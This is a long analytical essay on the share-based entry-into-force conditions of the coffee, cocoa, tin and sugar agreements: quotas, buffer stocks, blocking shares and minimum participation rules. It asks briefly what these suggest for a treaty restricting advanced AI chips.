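# Producer-share conditions for entry into force: coffee, cocoa, tin and sugar agreements, and what they suggest for an AI treaty

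## What commodity agreements were and why they needed most of the trade

A commodity agreement is a treaty between exporting and importing countries about trade in one raw material, often meant to steady its price. From the 1950s on, governments concluded such treaties for coffee, cocoa, tin and sugar. Negotiators usually included a share condition, a rule that the treaty takes effect only when countries holding a set percentage of exports, imports, production, consumption or votes have accepted it. Many treaties on other subjects count only the number of ratifying states. Commodity agreements counted trade instead because of how they tried to influence the market.

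Coffee growers cannot respond quickly to a high price because a tree takes three to five years to bear. It then bears for twenty-five to forty years, and growers will generally pick the crop whatever the price. Bilder, who chaired the drafting group at the United Nations coffee conference, wrote in *The International Coffee Agreement* in 1963 that farmers had planted heavily during the boom after the Second World War and that the new trees began bearing in the early 1950s. Between 1954 and 1962, the average wholesale price fell from about 79 cents a pound to less than 35. More than twelve countries earned between 30 and 80 percent of their foreign exchange from coffee.

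Tin supply and demand also responded weakly to price. *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, a US Bureau of Mines circular by Witzig, cites short-run elasticities of 0.42 for supply and between -0.1 and -0.5 for demand. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity of demand is -0.25, the price has to fall by roughly 20 percent before buyers will take an extra 5 percent of tin.

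Exporters therefore had a stronger interest in control than importers did. Importers wanted secure supplies at a fair price, but according to Bilder, importers of coffee got little in return for their obligations beyond the hope of economic and political stability in the producing countries. The US government defended its membership mainly on foreign policy grounds.

### Export quotas and buffer stocks

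Governments relied on two main tools. (Wheat used a third, contracts to buy and sell set amounts within an agreed price range.)

An export quota is a limit on how much of a commodity a member may export in a period. The coffee agreement of 1962 listed a basic quota for every exporting member in an annex. Brazil's was 18 million bags of 60 kilograms, out of a total of about 45.6 million. Before each year the Coffee Council, on which all members sat, was to estimate world imports and the likely sales of non-members, then allow each exporter the same percentage of its basic quota. During the year it could reduce that percentage to support the price or raise it to lower the price. The agreement set no price range, only the general aim of keeping prices from falling below their 1962 level. If a member exported more than its quota, the Council deducted the excess from a later quota. The deduction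 doubled the second time, and the third time the member risked expulsion.

A buffer stock is a store of a commodity whose manager buys when prices are low and sells when they are high. The tin agreements used one. The Tin Council set a floor price and a ceiling price and divided the range between them into three sectors. The manager had to buy when the price fell below the floor, until it recovered or his money ran out, and to sell when it rose above the ceiling, until it came down or his tin ran out. He could be a net buyer in the lower sector and a net seller in the upper one, but needed the Council's express permission to trade at all in the middle. If buying seemed unlikely to keep the price from falling below the floor, the Council could also impose export quotas, one quarter at a time.

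Under the fifth tin agreement, which began in 1976, producers had to supply 20,000 tonnes of tin or the equivalent in cash, and consumers could volunteer the same amount again. World mine output in 1978 was about 235,000 tonnes by Witzig's figures, so the compulsory stock equalled about a month's production. Buffer stocks and export quotas did little against a shortage, because a stock manager who had run out of tin could not lower the price, and raising a quota did not produce more coffee. The U.S. International Trade Commission found that strong upward pressure on prices had generally overwhelmed every type of control.

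### What a large outsider does to a quota

In an invented example, buyers worldwide will take 100 million bags of coffee a year at the price exporters want, but exporters have 120 million bags to ship. Country N has 30 million of them and the other exporters have 90 million. If everyone joins an agreement, each ships five-sixths of what it has. Now suppose N stays out and, encouraged by the good price, raises its exports by half.

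| Case (millions of bags) | N ships | Others ship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Everyone joins | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| N stays out, others keep their quotas | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| N stays out, others cut to hold the price | 45 | 55 | 100 |

In the third row, the members have given up 15 million bags of sales, yet the market is as full as it was without an agreement. In the fourth, they hold the price but ship only 55 million of their 90 million bags, while N sells everything it has at the price their restraint keeps up. Any member can see this, which gives each of them a constant incentive to leave.

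N does this damage because it is large. If the outsider exported 3 million bags instead of 30 million and also expanded by half, the other exporters would need to ship only about 2 percent less than if it had joined, compared with 27 percent less when N is outside. An agreement can therefore work without a few small exporters. But under a rule that counted only countries, the treaty could start with thirty small exporters inside and N outside, which is the argument for counting trade. A buffer stock has the same weakness, because the manager's purchases raise the price for every seller, and if an outsider mines more tin, the manager has to buy more.

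Producers had learned this before the war. In 1929 companies with some 20 percent of world tin production formed an association to hold surplus metal off the market. Witzig says it was largely ineffectual, even after the Netherlands East Indies and the major Bolivian producers had joined, because output from non-members stayed high and American demand did not recover. Since demand had collapsed, the poor result can't be blamed on non-members alone. Brazil's experience with coffee is perhaps better evidence. Brazil grew over 85 percent of the world's coffee when it began restricting supply in 1905, according to the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025). The higher prices drew in growers elsewhere, and by 1940 Brazil's share had fallen to 55 percent.

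The post-war agreements never included every producer. The World Bank puts their members' share of world production at about 65 percent on average, and far lower for wheat. These figures include what countries consumed at home, so they are not directly comparable with shares of exports.

### Why importers had to join

Having nearly all the exporters was not enough either. By September 1960 a short-term coffee agreement covered twenty-eight producing countries with about 90 percent of world exports, but no importing countries. Some members broke their quotas. Bilder explains that this was hard to police, partly because the importers were outside the agreement and partly because the members had never settled which exports counted. He adds that the quotas were too high to affect the price much anyway.

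An exporting government will enforce its own quota poorly if it wants to cheat or cannot control its traders. The importing country's customs service has no motive to cheat. The 1962 agreement therefore required every shipment of coffee from one member to another to have a certificate of origin, a document identifying the country that grew it. The exporting country sent a copy to the International Coffee Organization in London. Importing members promised to refuse any coffee from a member that arrived without a certificate, and to report their imports so that the Organization could check them against the quotas.

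Importing members also promised to limit their purchases from non-members. The limit applied if, three months after the agreement began or at any later time, members accounted for less than 95 percent of world exports as measured in 1961. Each importing member would then buy no more from non-members, taken as a group, than it had on average over the three years before the agreement started. In the invented case, this would have stopped N from selling its extra bags to members.

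All this depended on the big buyers taking part. The United States took about half of the world's coffee imports, so if it had stayed out, exporters could have sold uncertified coffee in a market as large as all the others combined. Even much smaller gaps caused trouble. The short-term agreement had exempted sales to countries that drank little coffee, and some of that coffee was re-exported to the ordinary markets, notably from East Germany and Bulgaria. European importers objected that the new obligations were burdensome and conflicted with their efforts to free trade, but the exporters and the United States prevailed.

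### Two groups with equal votes

The division of members into exporters and importers came from the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*, dated 24 March 1948. Its chapter VI set out when governments could make agreements to control trade in a raw material. They first had to find that a burdensome surplus or widespread unemployment existed or was expected, and that the market would not correct it in time. No such agreement could run more than five years without renewal. On matters of substance, the countries mainly interested in importing the commodity were to have as many votes in total as those mainly interested in exporting it.

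The Charter never entered into force, but UN commodity conferences still followed its rules on commodities. The UN Economic and Social Council had recommended an earlier draft of those rules to governments in March 1947. The first tin agreement repeated their phrase about a "burdensome surplus".

The two groups had equal votes, and governments divided each group's votes among its members mostly by trade. In the coffee agreement each group had 1,000 votes. Every member received a few basic votes, normally five, and the rest depended on the size of its quota or imports. No member could hold more than 400 votes, which limited the United States. The tin agreement divided votes in a similar way. In 1979 Malaysia held 363 of the producers' 1,000 votes and the United States held 257 of the consumers' 1,000. Most important decisions on coffee needed two-thirds of the votes in each group, counted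 separately, so neither group could outvote the other.

The voting rules were another reason, besides policing, to require a large share of both exports and imports. Each group kept its 1,000 votes however few countries belonged to it. If an agreement had started with most exporters but only a handful of importers, those importers would have held half the votes on quotas while buying little of the coffee.

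### From signature to entry into force

A government joins a treaty in stages, and most of the difficulties with share conditions arose between stages. The first stage is signature. Fifty-four governments signed the coffee agreement by the closing date of 30 November 1962, but signing did not by itself oblige any of them to carry it out.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. Governments often need their legislature to agree first; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favor. The state then deposits a signed document, the instrument of ratification, with the depositary, which keeps the treaty and counts who has joined. For coffee, the depositary was the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Acceptance, approval and accession are other forms of consent and have the same effect here.

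With each deposit, the depositary adds to the running total that country's annex share, which is the percentage or number of votes the treaty's annex gives it. The treaty begins once there are enough full ratifications to meet the share condition. This is called definitive entry into force.

Ratification could take a year or more, and prices could keep falling in the meantime. Negotiators therefore allowed provisional entry into force, which let an agreement start before enough states had ratified it. This usually meant counting states that had only promised to apply the treaty provisionally, that is, within their own laws and before ratifying. The coffee agreement entered into force provisionally on 1 July 1963 among thirty-seven countries. Only eighteen had ratified it, and the other nineteen had deposited notifications that they intended to. Bilder thought their status "quite ambiguous"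 and better understood as a moral commitment than a legal one.

If full ratifications still fell short at the deadline, the governments that had ratified could meet and decide to bring the treaty into force among themselves.

### The agreements, and the question they raise

Governments concluded a long series of treaties on the four commodities. The treaties' dates come from Bilder, Witzig, the World Bank and *International Commodity Agreements*, an article on the agreements made after 1976.

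- **Sugar:** agreements of 1953, 1958, 1968 and 1977. The last ended in 1984, according to the World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*.
- **Tin:** five agreements that took effect in July of 1956, 1961, 1966, 1971 and 1976, and a sixth concluded in 1981. The system collapsed in 1985.
- **Coffee:** an inter-American agreement of 1940, short-term pacts among producers in 1957, 1958 and 1959, and the worldwide agreement of 1962. The quota system that it founded broke down in 1989.
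- **Cocoa:** an agreement of 1972 and its successors, among them one of 1980. Governments gave up the price controls in 1993.

A treaty limiting the most capable AI models could face the problem of country N if a state that produces advanced AI chips (the processors and attached memory used to train and run those models) stayed outside the treaty and kept supplying the chips. The treaty could borrow the share condition and take effect only when the states that produce most of these chips have ratified it. How far does the record of the coffee, cocoa, tin and sugar agreements support doing so?

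## How the share conditions were written

To write a share condition, negotiators had to agree on what to measure, which year's figures to use, how much would be enough, and what to do if governments were slow to ratify. The sixth tin agreement, concluded at Geneva on 26 June 1981, dealt with these points more fully than the earlier tin agreements. Its entry-into-force clause is article 55 of the United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982).

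### Article 55 of the sixth tin agreement

The article set out four steps.

1. The agreement would start definitively on 1 July 1982, or on any later date, once producing countries with at least 80 percent of production and consuming countries with at least 80 percent of consumption had ratified it.
2. Failing that, it would start provisionally on 1 July 1982 if countries with at least 65 percent on each side had either ratified or notified the depositary that they would apply it provisionally.
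3. If neither pair of percentages had been met by 1 June 1982, the UN Secretary-General had to invite the governments that had ratified or given such a notification to a decision meeting. They could put the agreement into force among themselves, definitively or provisionally, in whole or in part, on a date of their choice.
4. If the agreement was still only provisional 18 months after its predecessor expired, the governments that had ratified could make it definitive among themselves by mutual consent. Otherwise it would simply continue provisionally.

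The percentages came from two annexes. Annex A listed nine producers: Malaysia with 35.15 percent, Thailand with 19.28, Indonesia with 18.62, Bolivia with 15.61, Australia with 5.95, and four others with less than 2 percent each. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together held 73.05 percent, enough to pass the lower test but not the higher one. Adding Australia and Rwanda would have raised their total to 79.92 percent, still short, while adding Bolivia alone would have raised it to 88.66, which was enough. Consumers had to pass a separate test using annex B, so extra producers could not make up for missing consumers.

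Under the first step, definitive entry remained possible after 1 July 1982, but the second step's 65 percent test applied only on that day. The date for calling a decision meeting was a month earlier, which gave governments time to act before the old agreement expired. Article 55 set no minimum attendance for the meeting and no majority for its decision, but the governments that agreed could bring the treaty into force only "among themselves". Governments used this procedure in June 1982.

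A promise of provisional application could be weak. Under article 53, a government could notify the depositary that its own laws prevented it from paying into the buffer stock, the agreement's main tool. It then lost its vote on several chapters, including the one on running the buffer stock, and could stay a provisional member for only 12 months unless the Tin Council allowed more. But nothing in article 55 stopped its percentage from counting toward the 65 percent required, so the agreement could pass the lower test with the help of governments that would contribute nothing to the buffer stock.

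### The tin and coffee conditions compared

The first tin agreement had a much simpler clause. The UK Government's *International Tin Agreement* (1956), signed in 1954, required ratification by producers holding 900 of the producers' 1,000 votes and by nine consuming countries holding 333 of the consumers' 1,000. The governments that had ratified then had to agree on a start date, with the assent of countries meeting the same thresholds. The article did not allow provisional entry into force and had no fallback if ratifications fell short.

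By the time of the United Nations' *Fifth International Tin Agreement* (1976), which governments concluded in 1975, the producers' threshold had risen to 950 votes and the consumers' had fallen to 300. Negotiators had also added provisional entry into force, for which a government's notice that it intended to ratify counted as much as a ratification.

The coffee agreements were more uniform. Article 64 of the *International Coffee Agreement, 1962* (United Nations, 1963) required twenty exporting countries with 80 percent of exports and ten importing countries with 80 percent of imports. The *International Coffee Agreement, 1968* (United Nations, 1968) kept these numbers but applied the percentages to votes instead of trade. The *International Coffee Agreement 1976* (United Nations, 1976) and the 1983 agreement (Irish Department of Foreign Affairs, 2007) did the same. The *International Coffee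 Agreement 2007* (UK Government, 2019) has a looser condition.

| Agreement | Producers or exporters | Consumers or importers | Where the weights came from | Shares for a provisional start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin 1954 | 900 of 1,000 votes | 9 countries, 333 of 1,000 votes | Annex | No provisional start |
| Coffee 1962 | 20 countries, 80% of exports | 10 countries, 80% of imports | Annex, trade in 1961 | Same |
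| Coffee 1968 | 20 members, 80% of votes | 10 members, 80% of votes | Annex | Same |
| Tin 1975 | 6 countries, 950 of 1,000 votes | 9 countries, 300 of 1,000 votes | Annex | Same |
| Coffee 1976 | 20 members, 80% of votes | 10 members, 80% of votes | Annex | Same |
| Tin 1981 | 80% of production | 80% of consumption | Annex, production in 1980 and consumption in 1978–80 | 65% on each side |
| Coffee 1983 | 20 members, 80% of votes | 10 members, 80% of votes | Votes on 30 September 1983 | Same |
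| Coffee 2007 | Two-thirds of votes | Two-thirds of votes | Votes on 28 September 2007 | Same |

In the last column, "same" means that the percentages did not change but promises counted alongside ratifications.

The cocoa agreements set a lower threshold for importers than for exporters. In 1975 the condition was five exporters with 80 percent of the basic quotas and importers with 70 percent of imports. By 2010 the importers' threshold had fallen to 60 percent, while the exporters' was still 80 percent.

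### Trade, production or votes

Coffee negotiators first counted exports, which makes sense for a treaty that controls exports, because coffee that Brazilians drink at home does not compete with other countries' exports. Tin negotiators counted mine production, with an exception for producers that used much of their own metal. Brazil's figure in the 1981 annex, for example, is for net exports.

Each country also had to be classed as a producer or a consumer. The coffee agreements classed countries by whether they exported more coffee than they imported. Under the 1954 tin agreement, governments declared their own category, and under the later tin agreements the Tin Council declared it with their consent. A country's category could change between treaties. Australia and Brazil were in the consumers' annex in 1954, but Australia was a producer by 1975 and Brazil by 1981.

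Large countries have less weight when a condition counts votes instead of trade, because every member gets basic votes and no member's votes may exceed a ceiling. The United States counted for 51.7 percent of coffee imports under the 1962 condition but had only 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes in the 1968 annex. Brazil had 39.2 percent of coffee exports in 1961 and 332 of the exporters' 996 votes in 1968. In the first tin agreement, the United States accounted for about 55 percent of the tonnage in the consumers' annex, but a ceiling limited it to 490 votes. Small countries have more weight under a vote count. The Dominican Republic, with 0.03 percent of tin consumption in the 1975 annex, had 5 of 1,000 votes.

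The 1975 cocoa agreement's condition for entry into force measured exporters by their basic quotas. Governments negotiate quotas, so a country that bargained for a larger quota also counted for more toward meeting the condition. The same was true of exporters' votes in the coffee agreements, because most of those votes were based on quotas.

### Fixed tables and live figures

A table of shares in an annex lets every government work out in advance which combinations of countries will be enough to bring the agreement into force, but the shares go out of date. Malaysia had 43.60 percent of production in the 1975 tin annex and 35.15 percent in the 1981 annex, while Thailand rose from 12.55 to 19.28 percent. Part of the change comes from the addition of Brazil and Rwanda to the list. A single base year can also be unrepresentative. The 1962 coffee annex used one year for everything, and the 1981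 tin annex used one year for mines and three for consumption.

Negotiators accepted old figures for the entry test but required updated ones for running the agreement. Under the sixth tin agreement, the entry test used the original table of producers' percentages, however long ratification took. The Tin Council then had to recalculate the percentages at its first session, and every year after that unless export controls were in force.

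The 1983 coffee agreement had no table for this purpose. It used members' votes as they stood on 30 September 1983, the day before the agreement was due to start, so the exact weights could change while governments were still deciding whether to ratify. The negotiators of the 2007 agreement instead used votes as of 28 September 2007, the day the Coffee Council adopted the text and four months before it opened for signature. They also specified that suspended votes would count, so a member that lost its voting rights would stay in the calculation.

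The total on which the percentages are based probably matters more than the year. The 1962 table covered nearly all world coffee trade, including countries that might never join. The later coffee conditions covered only members' votes. Under the 1962 and 1968 rules, the Council redistributed these votes whenever the membership changed.

In the earlier invented example, Country N had 25 percent of the coffee available for export. If the treaty required countries with 80 percent of all exports to join, it could not start without N. If it instead required 80 percent of members' votes and N had never been a member, the total would exclude N, and the other exporters could start the treaty without it. A share condition is meant to deal with a large exporter staying outside, and the second rule would fail to do so here.

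The tin annexes had a milder form of this problem. The percentages in the 1981 table were shares of the combined output of nine countries. The Soviet Union appeared only as a consumer, and only for its net imports, so the tin it mined counted on neither side. A producer missing from the table could ratify, but its ratification would not have changed the total.

### Minimum numbers of countries

Some conditions also required a minimum number of countries. The 1962 coffee agreement required twenty exporting countries and ten importing countries. According to its annex, the ten largest exporters shipped 81.5 percent of the total and the seven largest importers took 81.1 percent. The agreement therefore could not enter into force without at least ten smaller exporters and three smaller importers, even though a quota system can work without a few small exporters.

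In the tin agreements, the minimum of nine consuming countries had a clearer purpose. Without it, one or two countries could have made up the whole consumers' side and held half the votes on the Tin Council. In 1954 the United States alone held more than the 333 consumers' votes required, and in 1975 the United States and Japan together held 424 when 300 were enough. The minimum of six producers in 1975 had no effect. The five largest of the seven producers in the annex held 916 votes, so reaching the required 950 already took at least six countries.

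The tin agreement of 1981 and the coffee agreement of 2007 set no minimum number of countries for entry into force. In the tin agreement's annex, the European Economic Community, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union together accounted for 80.35 percent of tin consumption.

### Deadlines and the life of a promise

The first tin agreement had no deadline. Later agreements generally did, because each was due to replace one that was about to expire. The 1962 coffee agreement ran until 30 September 1968. Its successor opened for signature on 18 March 1968 and was to start on 1 October, leaving governments a little over six months to sign and ratify. The 1975 tin agreement tied its provisional start to the end of the fourth tin agreement, so if members extended the old treaty, the date for the new one would also move.

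With so little time, most negotiators let governments' promises count toward the required shares, and then had to decide how long a promise should last. Under the 1962 coffee agreement, a government had to promise to seek ratification as quickly as possible, and its provisional status ended no later than 31 December 1963. The 1968 and 1983 coffee agreements allowed three months after the planned start, though the 1983 agreement let the Council extend this for individual governments.

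The 1975 tin agreement had to end if it was still provisional a year after it began. If it became definitive, a government that had only announced its intention to ratify had 90 days to ratify or leave, unless the Council gave it longer. The 2007 coffee agreement could start provisionally at any time in the twelve months after 25 September 2008. Provisional operation would end on 25 September 2009 unless the participating governments agreed to continue it for a specific period.

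The agreements also differed in what could happen if the share conditions were not met. Under the 1962 coffee agreement, only governments that had ratified could decide to bring it into force among themselves. The 1968 and 1983 coffee agreements extended this right to governments that had promised to apply them provisionally, but the 2007 agreement limited it to ratifiers again. In all four, the governments "may" act by mutual consent. The 1981 tin agreement went further and required the Secretary-General to call a meeting. The 1975 tin agreement had no such fallback and could not begin without 950 and 300 votes, counting promises.

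### Territories and blocs

A single ratification could count for several members. In 1954 many tin producers were still colonies, and a consuming government could bring its territories in as separate producing members. The United Kingdom's ratification of 15 December 1954 covered its own 145 votes as a consumer and 418 of the producers' 900 votes, 360 for Malaya and 58 for Nigeria.

Independent coffee-exporting countries could join as a group, and several African states formed one, OAMCAF, the African and Malagasy coffee organization. The 1962 condition required twenty exporting "countries", but the 1968 condition required twenty exporting "Members", and a group was a single member for most purposes. Read literally, the 1968 condition counted the group only once toward the twenty, although its members' votes still counted toward the 80 percent threshold.

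The European Economic Community was harder to cover in these conditions, because its powers over trade were growing while its members remained parties to the treaties. The tin agreements of 1975 and 1981 defined "government" in the entry clause to include organizations like the Community. In the Tin Council, the Community could cast its members' votes on matters within its powers, but it had no additional votes.

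The consumers' annex of 1981 listed a subtotal of 27.15 percent for the Community, followed by separate figures for its members. The agreement did not specify whether the Community's signature alone would count for the whole 27.15 percent or whether each member had to act too. This did not matter in 1982 because the Community and all ten of its members gave notifications. Under the 2007 coffee agreement, the European Community had to declare that it alone was competent in these matters, and its member states could not become parties, so from then on the entire European share depended on the Community's decision.

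### Which way the thresholds moved

The thresholds for exporters and producers mostly fell. Coffee's fell from 80 percent to two-thirds. Tin's rose from 90 percent of votes in 1954 to 95 percent in 1975, then fell to 80 percent of production. Importers' thresholds fell for coffee and cocoa, but the share required of tin consumers rose from 30 percent of votes in 1975 to 80 percent of consumption in 1981.

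The likely reason is that the tin buffer stock had come to rely on consumers' money, so it was risky to start without most of the consumers. Their contributions were voluntary under the fifth agreement, but under the sixth a government that could not contribute gave up some of its votes. The rule for amendments changed in the same way. Under the 1954 and 1975 agreements, an amendment needed the approval of all the producers and of consumers with two-thirds of their group's votes. The 1981 agreement required at least 80 percent of the votes on each side.

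The lower thresholds in the 2007 coffee agreement also fit its functions. It had no export quotas and dealt mostly with statistics, studies, projects and promotion, which a large non-member cannot undermine as it can a quota. This explanation does not work for tin, because the producers' threshold fell in the 1981 agreement, which still had both a buffer stock and export controls.

The headline percentages also understate how much easier it became to start a tin agreement. Under the 1975 agreement, a provisional start needed the same votes as a definitive one, and the treaty had to end within a year if the ratifications did not follow. Under the 1981 agreement, a provisional start needed 65 percent on each side, and a meeting could decide to waive that threshold. The agreement could remain provisional for its full five-year term.

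## Which countries could block an agreement

A country has a blocking share if a treaty cannot meet its share condition without that country. If the treaty needs acceptance from countries with at least *q* percent of production, a country with *s* percent can block it when the others' share, 100 − *s* percent, is less than *q*. This means *s* must be more than 100 − *q*. At a threshold of 80 percent, a country needs more than 20 percent to block, because if it had exactly 20, the others would have the 80 percent required.

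The same rule applies to votes, and to groups of countries if their shares are added together. A higher threshold gives more countries a veto. At 95 percent, any country with more than 5 percent can block the agreement, while at 50 percent only a country with more than half can. Requiring a minimum number of producers also creates vetoes. If a treaty needs six producers out of seven, any two can together block it, whatever their size.

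Blocking here means preventing a treaty from entering into force automatically. If the treaty allowed for a meeting to decide whether to go ahead, the other governments could still choose to bring it into force.

### The sixth tin agreement

In the United Nations text, Malaysia had 35.15 percent of production and the other eight producers had 64.85 percent. Malaysia could therefore block the agreement from entering into force definitively, which required 80 percent, or provisionally, which required 65 percent. The other producers were 0.15 of a percentage point short of the provisional threshold. If the annex had listed one more producer, with output equal to half a percent of the listed total, Malaysia's share would have fallen below 35 percent and the others could have brought the agreement into force provisionally without it.

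Thailand had 19.28 percent, slightly too little to block a definitive start alone, but it could block one with any other producer, even Rwanda, which had 0.92 percent. Indonesia needed a partner with more than 1.38 percent, and Bolivia needed one with more than 4.39 percent. At the lower threshold, Thailand and Indonesia could block together with 37.90 percent, but Thailand and Bolivia could not, because the other producers had 65.11 percent, enough to meet it.

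Among consumers, the United States had 26.91 percent, enough to block the agreement alone at the 80 percent threshold but not at 65 percent. The European Economic Community, with 27.15 percent, could do the same if its members acted together. West Germany had the largest share of any member, at only 7.75 percent. If the United States and the Soviet Union, which had 9.09 percent, both stayed out, all the other consumers in the annex together had 64.00 percent, too little to meet even the lower threshold. Neither country had joined by June 1982, so the other governments had to rely on a decision meeting.

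Small consumers had almost no blocking power. Apart from the Community, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, the annex listed thirty-two consuming countries, which together had 19.65 percent. Even if all of them had stayed out, they could not have blocked even definitive entry into force.

### Coffee in 1962

The 1962 coffee agreement could enter into force only if the countries joining it had at least 80 percent of exports and at least 80 percent of imports, so countries with more than 20 percent of either could block it. According to annex D of the United Nations text, Brazil had 39.2 percent of exports and the United States had 51.7 percent of imports. Each could block the agreement alone, and no other country could. Colombia, the second-largest exporter, had 13.1 percent of exports, and even with the third-largest it had only 19.1 percent, too little to block.

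Importers other than the United States could block the agreement if they acted together. France, West Germany and Italy together had 21.0 percent of imports, just enough to block it, so European importers' objections at the conference had some influence.

The United States and Brazil could each still block the agreement after negotiators switched from counting trade to counting votes in 1968. Blocking took a little over 200 votes, and the United States had 400 and Brazil 332. To end the American veto, negotiators would have had to cap each country at 200 votes instead of 400.

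The 1962 coffee agreement limited the power of a lone objector in the Coffee Council. A single member with 400 votes could defeat any decision that needed two-thirds of its group's votes. But if no more than three exporters or three importers had defeated a proposal, the Council could vote again within 48 hours. If no more than two blocked it on the second vote, the Council could vote a third time within another 24 hours. If only one exporter or one importer blocked it on the third vote, the proposal passed. The agreement had no similar rule for entry into force, so Brazil or the United States could hold up the treaty alone until the deadline for a decision by the ratifying governments.

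### Bolivia and the fifth tin agreement

The 1975 tin agreement had the strictest producers' condition. Producers holding at least 950 of the 1,000 producer votes had to join, so any producer with more than 50 votes could block the agreement. Under the United Nations text, four countries had enough votes to do so: Malaysia with 426, Bolivia with 179, Indonesia with 138 and Thailand with 126. Australia, Nigeria and Zaire had between 39 and 47 votes each, so none of them could block it alone, but any two could together.

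This agreement did not provide for a decision meeting, so a government with a veto could stop it altogether. Bolivia's notice that it intended to ratify arrived on 30 June 1976, the day before the planned start.

Entry into force required consuming countries with only 300 votes, so consumers with more than 700 votes had to stay out to block it on votes alone. The United States had 259, and reaching that threshold would have taken the seven largest consumers, which had 707 together. The agreement also needed nine consuming countries, which gave small consumers some power as a group. Any twenty of the twenty-eight in the annex could block by staying out, even the twenty smallest, which had 263 votes in total.

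| Condition | Needed to block | Who could block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee 1962, exporters, 80% | More than 20% | Brazil |
| Coffee 1962, importers, 80% | More than 20% | United States |
| Tin 1975, producers, 950 votes | More than 50 votes | Malaysia, Bolivia, Indonesia, Thailand |
| Tin 1975, consumers, 300 votes | More than 700 votes | Nobody |
| Tin 1981, producers, 80% | More than 20% | Malaysia |
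| Tin 1981, producers, 65% | More than 35% | Malaysia |
| Tin 1981, consumers, 80% | More than 20% | United States, European Economic Community |
| Tin 1981, consumers, 65% | More than 35% | Nobody |

Between 1975 and 1981, Bolivia, Indonesia and Thailand lost their individual vetoes, while the United States and the Community gained one over definitive entry into force.

A country that can block an agreement may not want to. Malaysia had the largest share of any producer in both tin agreements, yet it was the first to ratify each one among the governments that brought them into force.

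### Why a threshold can bring countries in

Economists call these conditions minimum participation rules. They have studied them mostly in environmental treaties, where a country benefits from other countries' efforts whether or not it joins. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites a survey by Rutz which found that almost all environmental treaties have such a rule. For example, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of 1986 consumption.

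Like Country N in the coffee example, each country does best if the others restrain themselves and it does not. Gerber and colleagues note that stable groups usually turned out small in 1990s models by Barrett and others, which let a treaty start with any number of members. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why governments that are tempted to stay outside would agree to "tie their hands" with a threshold. In their model, countries choose the threshold before deciding whether to join, and they can settle on one that holds together a sizable group, though not necessarily everyone.

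*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) describes an experiment in which six players start with 10 points each. A player can give up all 10 to make a contribution, and each contribution gives 4.5 points to every player, including those who gave nothing. A single contributor gives up 10 points and gets back 4.5, so without a treaty nobody contributes and everyone keeps 10. If all six contribute, each receives six times 4.5, or 27.

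Now suppose the players can sign a treaty that commits them to contribute only if enough of them join. The table gives the payoffs when exactly the required number join.

| Members required | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Everyone gets if one member refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | No outsiders | 10 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 | 10 |

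With a threshold of six, if one player refuses to join, none of the six contributes. A player therefore gets 27 points by joining and 10 by refusing. With a threshold of two, the treaty is not worth joining, because members would end up with 9 points instead of 10.

With a threshold of five, one player can stay outside and collect 32.5, so each player wants to be the one outside. McEvoy points out in *Not It* that most such groups do not require every user of the shared benefit to take part, which leaves this incentive in place. A player who does not know who will be outside should still prefer a threshold of six, because it guarantees 27, while the average payoff at five is about 24.2.

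A threshold puts this pressure only on countries whose refusal would stop the treaty. In 1981 the tin agreement could not enter into force automatically without Malaysia, but it could without Thailand if every other producer joined.

Conditional membership also protects countries that join early. An exporter that ratified the 1962 coffee agreement did not have to limit its exports until enough others had accepted the treaty or promised to apply it. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study of treaty ratification, describes such rules as a way to address governments' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate.

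Even so, a treaty that everyone wants can fail, because a player who expects somebody else to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Theorists often set this outcome aside by assuming that players will not settle on a choice that leaves them indifferent. Gerber and colleagues also object to models, such as Carraro and colleagues', in which countries choose the threshold by unanimous vote, because somebody has to choose the voting rule as well, and one could keep adding earlier stages without end.

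### The price of an indispensable country

The players above are identical. Suppose instead that one of them, P, gains only 1.5 points from each contribution. If all six contribute, P ends up with 9 points, less than the 10 it would have without a treaty. P will join only if the others pay it, and the amount depends on whether they need P.

With a threshold of six, the treaty fails if P refuses, leaving P with 10 points. A transfer of 1 point is therefore enough to make joining no worse for P than refusing. The other five would each fall from 27 points to 10 if P refused, so to keep the treaty each would transfer up to 17 points, for a total of 85 from the five.

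With a threshold of five, the other five countries can go ahead without P. P gets 17.5 points outside the treaty, so it will want a transfer of at least 8.5 points to join. The others already have 22.5 points each, and P's contribution would bring each of them only 4.5 more, so they would transfer at most 22.5 points in total.

| Points | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least that P would accept | 1 | 8.5 |
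| Most that the others would pay | 85 | 22.5 |

Making P indispensable lowers the minimum compensation it would accept to join but nearly quadruples the maximum it could obtain. The actual amount depends on bargaining. P is in a strong position because it has little to lose if the treaty fails, while a player that stood to gain 17 points would find it harder to threaten convincingly to stay out. P also does better by waiting until the other five have committed and only its signature is missing.

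A country able to block a commodity agreement could be offered a larger export quota or a more favorable price range in return for joining. Not every concession served this purpose. An annex to the 1962 coffee agreement let Haiti, the Dominican Republic, Congo (Leopoldville), Rwanda and Burundi temporarily exceed their basic quotas, although all five were small exporters whose combined share was far too small to block the agreement.

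Research on unequal countries mostly supports the idea that a country can gain from being reluctant to join an agreement. Macé and Treibich (2017), in *Optimal Voting Rules under Participation Constraints*, studied how to divide votes in an international union that countries may decline to join. If efficiency were all that mattered, each country's votes would be proportional to its stake. But when participation is voluntary, the countries with the least reason to join should get extra weight, and if the union cannot enforce its decisions, giving some members a veto may help. In commodity agreements, by contrast, the entry conditions gave Brazil and Malaysia vetoes because of the size of their trade, whether or not they were reluctant to join.

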